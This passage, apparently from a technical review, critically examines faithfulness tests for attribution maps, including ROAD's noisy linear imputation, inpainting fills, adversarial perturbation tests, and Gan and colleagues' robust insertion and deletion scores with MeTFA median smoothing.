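Noisy linear imputation is the core of Remove and Debias (ROAD), a test that Rong and colleagues proposed as a replacement for ROAR. It sets every removed pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with direct neighbours counting twice as much as diagonal ones:

$$x_a=\frac16\sum_{b\in S(a)}x_b+\frac1{12}\sum_{b\in C(a)}x_b$$

Here $S(a)$ is the set of four pixels that share a side with pixel $a$, and $C(a)$ is the set of four that touch it only at a corner. Each removed pixel gives one equation. Where removed pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation, so the method solves all the equations together. In this small grid, $p$ and $q$ are missing from the middle of an edge between a dark area and a bright one:

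$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.8&0.8\\0.2&p&q&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}\qquad p=\frac{0.6+q}{6}+\frac{2.0}{12},\quad q=\frac{2.4+p}{6}+\frac{2.0}{12}$$

The solution is $p=0.37$ and $q=0.63$. If the original values were 0.2 and 0.8, the fill has softened the edge but left it visible. If both were 1.0, as part of a small highlight, the fill has removed the highlight. The fill roughly restores whatever can be predicted from the surrounding pixels and removes the rest. Black pixels would have removed both the edge and the highlight, but would have left a dark hole.

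More natural replacements change what the test measures. In a linear model, removing a pixel now affects the output only to the extent that the pixel differs from the value its neighbours predict. Removing a pixel from an evenly blue sky therefore has almost no effect, however large the pixel's weight.

#### What the noise does

The last step adds a small random value to each filled pixel, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1. Without it, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted mean of its neighbours, which original pixels almost never do. A network could learn to detect this and recover the mask, which could then reveal the class.

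The right amount of noise depends on the image. Too little leaves the filled regions unnaturally smooth, while too much adds grain that stands out, especially against a plain background, and that may itself affect the model's output.

The random seed seems to have little effect on ROAD scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran ROAD on ImageNet with three seeds, which controlled both the noise and the removal order, and the scores had standard deviations of at most 0.003. These runs did not test other values of $\sigma$. A deviation of 0.003 is also about as large as some of the gaps between methods. On two of the three classifiers, the paper's new method was within about 0.001 to 0.003 of a rival when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

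### What ROAD gained

Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each in a plain version and three versions that use smoothing noise. They ranked the methods with the original model and again with retrained models. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN) they had trained to fill gaps in images. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

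| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: original and retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10: original and retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10: the two removal orders, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101: original and retrained, most relevant first | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Food-101: original and retrained, least relevant first | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
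| Food-101: the two removal orders, original model | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

With noisy linear imputation, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods. This is the best-supported result, because it also held on Food-101, a set of larger food photographs. Rong and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers can skip retraining. Without it, ROAD takes 33 seconds per attribution method on CIFAR-10, or 0.9% of the time ROAR takes.

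Agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either is right. The retrained models in these comparisons also used the linear fill. When ROAD was compared with ROAR itself, which replaces removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.66.

The agreement also doesn't mean that the filled images look normal to the original model. The next table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the half of the pixels that smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Its accuracy on intact images was 84.5%.

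| Fill | Original model | Retrained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 14.7% | 75.0% | 60.3 points |
| Noisy linear | 45.6% | 67.5% | 21.9 points |
| GAN | 66.6% | 70.7% | 4.2 points |

The gap is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the original model loses to unfamiliarity, although mask leakage probably inflates the retrained model's accuracy with the fixed colour. Linear imputation removes most of this loss, but a substantial amount remains. The GAN does much better at this level of removal, but with 90% of the pixels missing, its gap grows to 34 points, about the same as for linear imputation.

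### Whether the consistency held up

Rong and colleagues also presented ROAD as more consistent between the two removal orders. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the orders was 0.58 instead of 0.01. On Food-101, however, the correlation without retraining was −0.03, worse than the 0.32 for a fixed colour. They point out that the Food-101 curves lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. This may well explain the low correlation, but close curves are common in practice.

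Some users have overstated the claim. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, reports ROAD scores for only one removal order because the original paper supposedly found the same results for both orders.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested ROAD in both removal orders on a ResNet-18 for satellite images and an Inception-v4 for food photographs. None of the correlations between the four resulting rankings of eight methods reached 0.8, the paper's threshold for a strong correlation. This contradicts Rong and colleagues less than it seems to, because their own correlation of 0.58 would also have missed the threshold, and because four of the six pairs of rankings compare different models on different data, where the most faithful method may really differ.

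The two removal orders can also disagree because the image contains redundant information. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of a map whose top pixels are scattered across a ship. Either the marked or the unmarked pixels are enough to recognize the ship, so the output stays high whichever set the test removes. The map therefore scores badly when the test removes its top pixels first and well when it removes them last. Both results are correct, and forcing them to agree would hide the redundancy.

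A more serious problem is that imputation works better for some mask shapes than for others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between directly neighbouring pixels is 0.89, so linear imputation can restore isolated pixels quite accurately, but not the inside of a large block. A speckled map may therefore appear to highlight nothing important, because imputation has restored most of the information that was removed.

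Results from Song and colleagues fit this explanation. Blurring an attribution map without using the model improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and the filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 76. Both counts are slightly higher than those for ROAR, so ROAD was no better on this point.

The method is also limited to data in which neighbouring features resemble each other. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) concludes that ROAD applies only to images. Averaging the surrounding words does not recover a missing word, and the columns of a patient's record have no natural neighbours to average.

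### Inpainting and the husky in the snow

A generative model can fill in removed pixels more convincingly than a weighted mean, a technique called inpainting. In Rong and colleagues' tests, the images filled by a GAN looked the most natural, and a network trained to find the filled pixels performed worst on them. But the GAN also added false details, such as new markings on a dog's coat, and the rankings from the two removal orders showed no agreement.

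Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, removed whole object parts instead of pixels. They used photographs in which annotators had outlined parts such as heads and legs. They added up or averaged the attribution within each part, then inpainted the parts in order of importance. The inpainted images were closer to the originals than masked ones, by a statistical measure of distance between data sets. Inpainting a part also removes its outline, whereas masking leaves a silhouette from which the model may still recognize the object.

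For one vision transformer, removing the most important parts first gave average accuracies between 22.3% and 24.0% across all the explanation methods. Without a random-order control, it is hard to tell whether these scores are close because the maps are similar or because the test is insensitive.

Badisa and Channappayya chose the inpainting model MI-GAN because they wanted background where parts had been removed. Two other candidates, LaMa and ZITS, painted the missing parts back in. Their choice makes sense if the classifier relies on the object, but an auditor can't assume that it does.

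Picard and colleagues make this objection with a well-known example, a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, a good inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the surrounding winter scene. If the test removes the dog, the inpainting model may paint snow there too, which adds evidence for the class.

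Suppose the classifier's output is the share of the picture covered by snow, and a photograph is 40% snow, 40% trees and 20% dog. One attribution map ranks the snow first, then the trees, then the dog, and another swaps the snow and the trees. Assume inpainting restores the snow and the trees but replaces the dog with snow.

| Map | Deletion score, black fill | Deletion score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|
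| Snow, trees, dog | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Trees, snow, dog | 0.24 | 0.42 |

With black fill, the faithful map scores clearly better. With inpainting, the output stays at 0.4 until the dog disappears and then rises to 0.6 with either map. The assumption becomes less realistic as more of the picture is removed, but the early steps alone are enough to undermine the test, because the two maps should differ there.

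Picard and colleagues also used a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, to fill in the areas removed by two different masks. One mask consisted of random pixels and the other had a clear structure, but the two reconstructions had nearly the same content and would have received similar deletion scores. The score therefore depends on what the generator can reconstruct as well as on what the classifier uses.

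If the rest of the picture already implies snow, a low score for one patch of it is correct in the sense that the patch adds little information. But someone checking the classifier for hidden biases needs to know that it relies on snow, and this version of the test would hide that reliance.

### An image that is empty for the model

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the model but not on the photograph, because a fill that looks empty to a person may not be empty for a network. So they search for an image that produces no activity at the input to the model's last layer.

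Let $f_\ell$ be the model without its last layer. The search works with the image's frequency components, each of which has a magnitude and a phase. It fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over the data set, which helps the image resemble a natural one, and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2\qquad x^*=\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*})$$

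Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequency components back into pixels. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros, and the class scores equal that layer's constant terms. The test then replaces removed pixels with the corresponding pixels of $x^*$. Picard and colleagues produced such images for nine networks, and the images looked very different from one another.

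On a ResNet50, this fill lowered class scores more efficiently than the standard fills while keeping the model's internal representations closer to those of ordinary images. This is good evidence that it is a better fill, but Picard and colleagues did not publish a ranking of attribution methods under it, so it remains unclear whether it would make the rankings more trustworthy.

The search may stop at a poor solution, as they acknowledge. It also optimizes $x^*$ as a complete image, but a deletion test uses mixtures of $x^*$ and a photograph, with edges where the two meet.

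Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. Adding a constant to every input of the last layer and adjusting that layer's biases to compensate would move the zero point without changing any predictions. In a ResNet50, whose last-layer inputs are averages of non-negative activations, zero at least means no response. It may not have such a clear meaning in other architectures.

Finally, replacing removed features with their values in $x^*$ still favours one attribution method. By the rule for linear models, Integrated Gradients gets the best possible score if it also uses $x^*$ as its reference input.

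### Changes too small to look unnatural

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid large replacements altogether. They change every pixel by a single brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most harms the prediction:

$$X^*=X+\tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss. The test starts from this adversarial image and restores the original pixel values in the order given by the attribution map. If the output recovers quickly, the area under the curve is large and the map gets a good score.

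They tried this on 15 combinations of data set and network, with 14 attribution methods and two controls that don't use the model, a random map and an edge detector. The new test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 cases. Deletion with black pixels ranked the random map last in only 2 cases and the edge detector second to last in only 3. The new test's rankings also agreed better across the 15 cases, with an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion. The output rose or held steady at 96.7% of the steps, which Nieradzik and colleagues interpret as a sign that the images stay in distribution.

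The trouble is that the test builds its perturbation from the gradient. For such small changes, a network is roughly linear, and then

$$f(X^*)\approx f(X)-\frac1{255}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Restoring pixel $i$ recovers $|\partial f/\partial x_i|/255$, so the best order ranks pixels by gradient size, regardless of what they contribute to the output. This gives gradient methods a large advantage in the test, and SmoothGrad and gradient saliency came first and second on all three data sets. Nieradzik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available.

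The same approximation explains why the curves are smooth, because under it restoring any pixel raises the output. The smoothness is therefore weak evidence of how familiar the images are to the network. An adversarial image may have a normal brightness histogram and still produce very unusual activations.

The test seems to be a good way to check which pixels the model is most sensitive to. It can't show what happens when evidence is missing, because making snow one level brighter doesn't remove it from the image.

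### Should the replacement depend on the image?

Linear imputation and inpainting adapt the fill to the photograph, so it blends in better but can restore the removed evidence. A fixed colour or Picard and colleagues' optimized image can't copy evidence from the photograph, but it doesn't match the surroundings. For now, Picard and colleagues prefer fills that don't depend on the photograph, though they accept that this brings back the trade-off between removing information and staying in distribution. They don't rule out that better image-dependent fills will become reliable enough.

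The husky objection is strongest when the evidence is spread over a wide area, like snow, grass or a repeated texture. It is much weaker for a small scratch or tumour, because the surrounding pixels don't predict it, so filling the region from its neighbours may be the better choice. But an auditor often doesn't know which kind of evidence the model uses, and needs a trustworthy attribution map to find out.

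## The view that scores should be averaged over noisy copies of the input

Even with a different fill, the map is still scored on only one image. A second photograph of the same goldfish, taken a moment later, would differ slightly at almost every pixel. If the top-ranked pixels support the prediction only at their exact values in the first photograph, a high insertion score may not carry over to the second. Gan and colleagues therefore make many noisy copies of the input, score the same map on each and average the scores.

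Those who favor averaging scores over noisy copies assume, as SmoothGrad does, that the explanation should barely change when noise barely changes the model's output. This is disputable because a model may depend on fragile features that a little noise destroys, and a faithful map of the original image might then have to include them.

### How the robust scores work

Let $x$ be the input, $M$ the attribution map and $f$ the model's output for the explained class. Let $A^+$ and $A^-$ be the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Gan and colleagues divide each area by the output on the intact input, and then average over the noise $\varepsilon$:

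$$\text{RI}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{A^+(x+\varepsilon,M)}{f(x+\varepsilon)}\right]\qquad \text{RD}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{A^-(x+\varepsilon,M)}{f(x+\varepsilon)}\right]\qquad \text{RO}=\text{RI}-\text{RD}$$

These are robust insertion, robust deletion and robust overall. The procedure is short:

1. Compute the map for the clean input and keep it.
2. Add one random draw of noise to the whole input.
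3. Run the insertion test on the noisy input, adding pixels in the order the kept map gives, and divide the area by the output on the complete noisy input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten draws and average the ten scores.
5. Do the same for deletion, and subtract.

Robust scores keep the original map and test whether it still works on the noisy copies, whereas a stability test computes a new map for each copy and measures how much the maps differ. A method that always highlights the centre is perfectly stable, but it would get a poor robust insertion score whenever the object is elsewhere.

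Averaging over ten noisy copies takes ten times as many model runs. At 112 steps per curve, the deletion and insertion curves for one map on one image take 2,240 runs instead of 224.

### Synonyms as noise

Text has no pixel values to disturb, so Gan and colleagues replace each word with a synonym, independently and with probability $p$. "The plot drags but the acting is superb" might become "The plot drags but the performing is brilliant". Each score in the attribution map stays at the same word position, so the high score for "superb" now applies to "brilliant".

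They extend three existing text scores in this way. Let $t_\varepsilon$ be the text after the synonym swaps. The superscript $-n$ means that the test removes the $n$ top-ranked words, and $+n$ means that it keeps only those words:

$$\text{RFDT}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,f(t_\varepsilon^{-n})\qquad \text{RST}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,f(t_\varepsilon^{+n})\qquad \text{RFAT}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,f(t'\circ t_\varepsilon^{+n})$$

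The robust feature deduction test (RFDT) corresponds to comprehensiveness, except that it reports the remaining output instead of the drop, so lower is better. The robust synthetic test (RST) corresponds to sufficiency in the same way, and higher is better. The robust feature augmentation test (RFAT) adds the top words to another text $t'$ chosen at random and checks whether the model then predicts the original text's class, so higher is again better.

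Synonym swaps are a cruder kind of noise than camera grain. A dictionary may list "hauls" as a synonym for "drags", but that swap removes the criticism from the review. The experiments did not require the predicted class to stay the same after the swaps, so some copies may have differed in meaning from the text for which the map was computed.

### The median test

Gan and colleagues needed the robust scores to evaluate their own smoothing method, the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA). Like SmoothGrad, MeTFA adds smoothing noise to the input and computes a map for each noisy copy. But it works with any attribution method, and it estimates the median of each pixel's sampled attribution scores instead of the mean.

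The median has a convenient property. Whatever the distribution of a pixel's scores, each sampled score has an even chance of falling below the true median, as long as ties are impossible. (For methods such as LIME, which give a pixel either 0 or 1, a tiny random addition to the scores breaks the ties.) The number of scores below the median therefore behaves like the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses, which gives a confidence interval even when $N$ is small. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, take the largest $k_1$ for which

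$$\sum_{i=0}^{k_1}\binom{N}{i}\frac{1}{2^N}\le\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

and set $k_2=N-k_1$. The interval runs from the $k_1$-th smallest score to the $k_2$-th smallest. The smoothed map gives the pixel the average of the scores ranked strictly between them:

$$S=\frac{1}{k_2-k_1-1}\sum_{a=k_1+1}^{k_2-1}e_{(a)}$$

where $e_{(a)}$ is the $a$-th smallest score.

With the default settings of $N=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the sum may not exceed 0.025. The chance of no heads in ten tosses is 1/1,024, the chance of at most one is 11/1,024, or 0.011, and the chance of at most two is 56/1,024, or 0.055. So $k_1=1$ and $k_2=9$. Suppose ten noisy copies give one pixel these scores:

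0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37, 0.40, 0.95

The interval is 0.30 to 0.40. The smoothed score, the average of the second to the eighth values, is 0.34. The plain average is 0.403 because the single value of 0.95 raises it.

This rule is slightly lopsided because it drops one score at the bottom and two at the top. A symmetric version would also include the ninth value and give 0.348. The interval is conservative, since it contains the true median with a probability of 98.8%, but this probability applies to one pixel at a time. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 590 intervals would still miss the true median on average. Gan and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of pixels because that would require many more samples.

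The same count can classify a pixel as significantly important if, with ten samples, at least nine of its scores reach a chosen threshold. The researchers applied this to a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a street scene, to find the surroundings that the model uses to recognize an object. The test kept the object and the highlighted surroundings, removed the rest, and averaged the quality of the segmentation over noisy copies. Compared with the ordinary map, the significance map highlighted 2% as much area for trees, 8% for cars and 40% for riders, and the score fell by less than 1% in each case. It makes sense that recognizing a rider takes more context, such as a bicycle. But the object always stays in the picture, so measuring how much the highlighted surroundings contribute would require a score for the object alone.

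Most of the gain in stability comes from combining several maps, and taking the median adds a little more. Gan and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of a pixel's attribution score across noisy inputs, averaged over pixels and images. For gradient saliency on a ResNet50, median smoothing with ten samples cut instability by more than half, but only to about 5% below SmoothGrad's. They compared the median and the mean only on stability, so the robust scores below could reflect averaging in general as much as the median test.

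### The ranking reversal

The main experiment used VGG16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It compared plain and smoothed maps from ScoreCAM, RISE and IGOS. IGOS searches for a small mask that lowers the class output as much as possible. The smoothing noise was always uniform, and the input noise was either uniform or Gaussian. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Map | Ordinary overall | Robust overall, uniform noise | Robust overall, Gaussian noise |
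|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM, plain | 0.4662 | 0.4119 | 0.5390 |
| ScoreCAM, smoothed | 0.4326 | 0.5694 | 0.8636 |
| RISE, plain | 0.4006 | 0.3118 | 0.3780 |
| RISE, smoothed | 0.3741 | 0.3955 | 0.8462 |
| IGOS, plain | 0.2358 | 0.2356 | 0.2512 |
| IGOS, smoothed | 0.2774 | 0.3342 | 0.2812 |

For ScoreCAM and RISE, whether smoothing helps depends on the input noise. The plain map does better on the ordinary score, but the smoothed map does better on both robust scores. For IGOS, the smoothed map does better on all three. ScoreCAM ranks first, RISE second and IGOS third on every score, whether the maps compared are plain or smoothed.

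Gan and colleagues suggest that the plain maps overfit by picking up fragile features or artifacts that happen to matter on the clean image, which raises their ordinary score. They compare such a map to a classifier that is very accurate on clean photographs but fails on noisy ones. Smoothing removes the fragile features, so the ordinary score falls slightly and the robust score rises.

That could well be right, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. RISE is a sampling method, and each RISE map in the study used 1,000 random masks. A smoothed RISE map combines ten such maps, so it draws on 10,000 masks, and some of its advantage could come from the extra sampling. Plain RISE with 10,000 masks would have been a fairer comparison. ScoreCAM involves no sampling, so its reversal does not have this problem.

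The selection of methods is also narrow. Gan and colleagues left out gradient saliency because they consider insertion and deletion unsuitable for gradient maps, and LIME because its maps contain only zeros and ones. The omission of gradient saliency matters because smoothing changes its maps most visibly.

In the text experiments, which used a set of toxic comments, smoothing LEMNA, an explanation method for recurrent networks, improved all three ordinary scores. It also improved the robust scores at swap rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Because the ordinary and robust scores agreed, these runs can't show what the robust scores detect that the ordinary ones miss.

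### An insertion score above 1

The reversal comes almost entirely from insertion, as the separate scores show. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion.

| Map | Insertion, clean | Insertion, uniform | Insertion, Gaussian | Deletion, clean | Deletion, uniform | Deletion, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM, plain | 0.6101 | 0.6187 | 0.9429 | 0.1439 | 0.2068 | 0.4039 |
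| ScoreCAM, smoothed | 0.5897 | 0.7718 | 1.2915 | 0.1571 | 0.2024 | 0.4279 |
| RISE, plain | 0.5556 | 0.4738 | 0.8626 | 0.1550 | 0.1620 | 0.4846 |
| RISE, smoothed | 0.5508 | 0.6600 | 1.2959 | 0.1767 | 0.2645 | 0.4497 |
| IGOS, plain | 0.3360 | 0.3288 | 0.4152 | 0.1002 | 0.0932 | 0.1640 |
| IGOS, smoothed | 0.3881 | 0.4295 | 0.5061 | 0.1107 | 0.0953 | 0.2249 |

With input noise, the smoothed map wins all six insertion comparisons but only two of the six deletion comparisons.

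Two of the insertion scores are about 1.29. Unlike an average probability, these scores can exceed 1 because the test divides each area by the output on the noisy image. If the noise reduces that output to nearly zero, the ratio becomes very large.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. It is arithmetic from the definition, with invented numbers. Suppose that in nine of ten draws the insertion area is 0.48 and the output on the noisy image is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.6. In the tenth draw the noise wrecks the prediction. The output is 0.05, the area is 0.30 and the ratio is 6. The average of the ten ratios is

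$$\frac{9\times0.6+6}{10}=1.14$$

although nine of them are 0.6. Dividing the average area by the average output gives a more sensible figure:

$$\frac{0.462}{0.725}=0.64$$

The choice between these two averages can also decide which map ranks higher. For example, a second map might do better in the nine ordinary draws, with an area of 0.56, and worse in the ruined one, with an area of 0.10.

| Map | Ratio in nine draws | Ratio in the tenth draw | Average of the ratios | Average area over average output |
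|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Map B is better in nine draws out of ten, but map A gets the higher robust insertion score. Subtracting robust deletion does not repair this, because the test divides both areas by the same output:

$$\text{RO}=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{A^+-A^-}{f(x+\varepsilon)}\right]$$

Each draw therefore counts in proportion to $1/f(x+\varepsilon)$. In the example, the ruined draw has 16 times the weight of any other. The score depends most on the draws where the model's output is lowest and there is hardly any prediction left to explain.

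*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes any faithfulness score as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. Adding input noise is meant to change only which inputs the test compares, but dividing by the noisy output also changes how heavily each input counts.

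Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, describe a similar problem with scores that divide by the model's confidence. They attribute the wide spread of two such scores, average drop and average gain, to near-zero denominators. This warning fits robust insertion better, because robust insertion has no upper limit. Average drop and average gain cannot exceed 100%, since the change in confidence in the numerator is never larger than the denominator.

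The published averages do not show how often a prediction collapsed. Each is a mean of 10,000 ratios, from ten noise draws for each of 1,000 images. A single draw with an area of 0.3 and an output of 0.001 would have a ratio of 300 and raise the mean by 0.03. A dozen such draws could account for the whole gap of 0.35 between the smoothed and plain ScoreCAM maps under Gaussian noise, if they affected only the smoothed map. That could happen by chance, because the algorithm draws new noise on each run, so the two maps may not have been scored on the same noisy copies. Gan and colleagues give no error bars for these scores.

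Collapsed predictions may not be the only cause, because replacing a noisy pixel with a blank one also removes its noise. A half-restored picture therefore contains half as many noisy pixels as the complete one, and the model may recognize it better. The insertion curve can then rise above its end point even on an ordinary draw.

Any of several simple changes would help. The test could divide the average area by the average output, or divide every draw by the output on the clean image, which gives all draws equal weight. Dividing each curve by its own maximum would cap the ratio at 1. Reporting how many noisy copies kept the original prediction would also help. The text versions avoid the problem because they do not divide by anything.

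### How strong was the noise?

The paper gives the Gaussian noise as N(0, 0.1) in the caption above the results but as N(0, 1) in the text. The 0.1 in the caption could be a variance or a standard deviation, so the standard deviation could be 0.32 or 0.1. The caption for the uniform results also gives N(0, 0.1), although the text describes uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The two captions can hardly both be right, because the same smoothed ScoreCAM maps score 0.8636 in one table and 0.5694 in the other.

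The noise level matters because the argument for the metric depends on the noise leaving the prediction mostly intact. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it probably meets that condition much better than the Gaussian noise did. The insertion scores above 1 also occur only with Gaussian noise. The uniform results are therefore better evidence, and they still show the reversal, though with smaller gaps (0.158 instead of 0.325 for ScoreCAM, and 0.084 instead of 0.468 for RISE).

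In the uniform results, the smoothed RISE map's insertion score oddly rises from 0.5508 on clean images to 0.6600 on noisy ones, while the plain map's falls from 0.5556 to 0.4738. If the smoothed map had only highlighted more robust features, its score should have fallen less than the plain map's, but there is no obvious reason for it to rise. Dividing by a lower output could raise the score, but it would tend to raise the plain map's score on the same noisy copies too. Perhaps the smoothed ranking does produce half-restored images that are much more robust to noise. A few extreme ratios could also raise the score.

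### Does matching noise favour smoothed maps?

The robust scores may also be circular. MeTFA adds noise to an image and builds a map that suits the noisy copies, and the robust scores then measure whether the map suits noisy copies of the same image. A smoothed map may score better because it was built for the conditions of the test.

Someone who wants a map that works across a neighbourhood of the image should build it from that neighbourhood, just as someone who measures contributions relative to black should use black as the reference. But the result is then weaker evidence that smoothing makes maps more faithful in general, because it might change with a different kind of noise.

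Gan and colleagues partly answer this by testing with a different type of noise from the one used for smoothing. Their maps, smoothed with uniform noise, also scored better when the input noise was Gaussian. For ScoreCAM and RISE, the advantage was even larger than with uniform input noise, although the stronger noise and the division problem may account for that.

Uniform and Gaussian noise are not very different, however. Both add an independent random amount with a mean of zero to every pixel. Each filter in the first layer of VGG16 computes a weighted sum of 27 input values, which makes the uniform noise close to Gaussian. After that step, the two kinds of noise differ mainly in strength.

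Their own stability results support this. Those experiments also used brightness noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The table shows the instability of gradient saliency on a ResNet50 (lower is better).

| Smoothing noise | Gaussian input noise | Uniform input noise | Brightness input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0457 | 0.0445 | 0.0170 |
| Gaussian | 0.0176 | 0.0154 | 0.0142 |
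| Uniform | 0.0208 | 0.0171 | 0.0142 |
| Brightness | 0.0409 | 0.0403 | 0.0104 |

Smoothing with Gaussian or uniform noise protects well against both of those kinds of noise. Smoothing with brightness noise protects against brightness changes but hardly at all against the other two. The paper has six such tables, covering different methods and networks. In all six, brightness smoothing was the best of the three against brightness noise, and Gaussian smoothing was the best against Gaussian noise.

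A mismatch can even make attributions less stable. On a ResNet50, plain ScoreCAM had an instability of 0.0112 under brightness noise. Uniform smoothing raised it to 0.0168 and Gaussian smoothing to 0.0201. Gradient saliency on a DenseNet169 also became slightly less stable. ScoreCAM was already very stable under brightness changes, so averaging over ten random draws probably added more variation than it removed. The paper's conclusion that stability carries over from one kind of noise to another is therefore too general. The faithfulness runs did not include brightness noise. These figures measure only stability, but they make brightness the obvious noise to try in the robust scores.

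A full answer needs a crossed design. Let $R_{ab}$ be the robust overall score of a map smoothed with noise $a$ and scored with noise $b$. If matching matters, then

$$R_{aa}>R_{ba}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{bb}>R_{ab}$$

so each map wins under its own noise. The image experiment used uniform smoothing only, which gives one row of this grid and leaves nothing to compare it with.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, used such a design for graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs, such as molecules, by passing messages along the edges. "Removing" an edge can mean deleting it, after which the network recomputes the weights of the remaining edges, or silencing its message while every weight stays the same. If a node averages three neighbours and two of the edges are removed, the remaining neighbour has a weight of 1 after deletion and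 1/3 after silencing.

They built one Integrated Gradients ranking with each kind of removal and scored both rankings with both kinds. In 9 of 11 combinations of data set and network, each ranking scored better than the other under the removal it was built with. As a control, they ran nine further combinations with a type of network for which the two removals are mathematically the same. The scores agreed to within 0.00001, so a programming error is an unlikely cause of the difference. With GNNExplainer, a method that learns a mask over the edges, both rankings scored better under their own removal in only 4 of 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave quite different rankings. In this setting, building a ranking with the removal used in the test is therefore an advantage, but it does not guarantee a better score.

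The experiment concerns ways of removing edges, and image noise could behave differently. Still, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) warns of the same risk in one of its own scores, which uses the same occlusion windows as its explanations and may therefore favour occlusion methods.

Testing on fresh random draws does not remove the problem. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines several attribution maps, with weights chosen to improve infidelity and other scores that average over random perturbations. It then evaluates the combined map on 200 new perturbations. This guards against weights that suit only the draws used to choose them, but the new perturbations are of the same kind, so the map keeps any advantage it gained from being tuned to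 that kind.

### Later variants and what they average over

Recent papers often measure faithfulness and robustness to noise separately. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces a vision transformer for medical images, reports deletion and insertion scores on clean images. Separately, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and measures how similar the maps remain. Møller and colleagues also measured the two properties separately, and computed robustness on only 100 of their 1,000 images because of the computation required. Separate scores let readers see which property changed, but neither approach checks whether the original map still works on a noisy copy, which robust insertion was designed to do.

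Some scores with similar names average over something else. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a robust fidelity score before they developed F-Fidelity. An explanation here is a small set of edges $S$ in a graph $G$. The usual fidelity scores remove all of $S$, or keep only $S$, and either can leave a graph unlike anything in the training data. The robust versions remove or keep a random part:

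$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)-f(G-E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big]\qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)-f(S+E_{\alpha_2}(G-S))\big]$$

$E_\alpha$ selects each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the usual scores, while $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ leaves the graph unchanged, so both scores are zero. The experiments used $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, with 50 random draws. These values keep the altered graphs close to the original but weaken the signal. For example, in one data set of molecules, the correct explanation has only two edges, and both survive in 81% of the draws.

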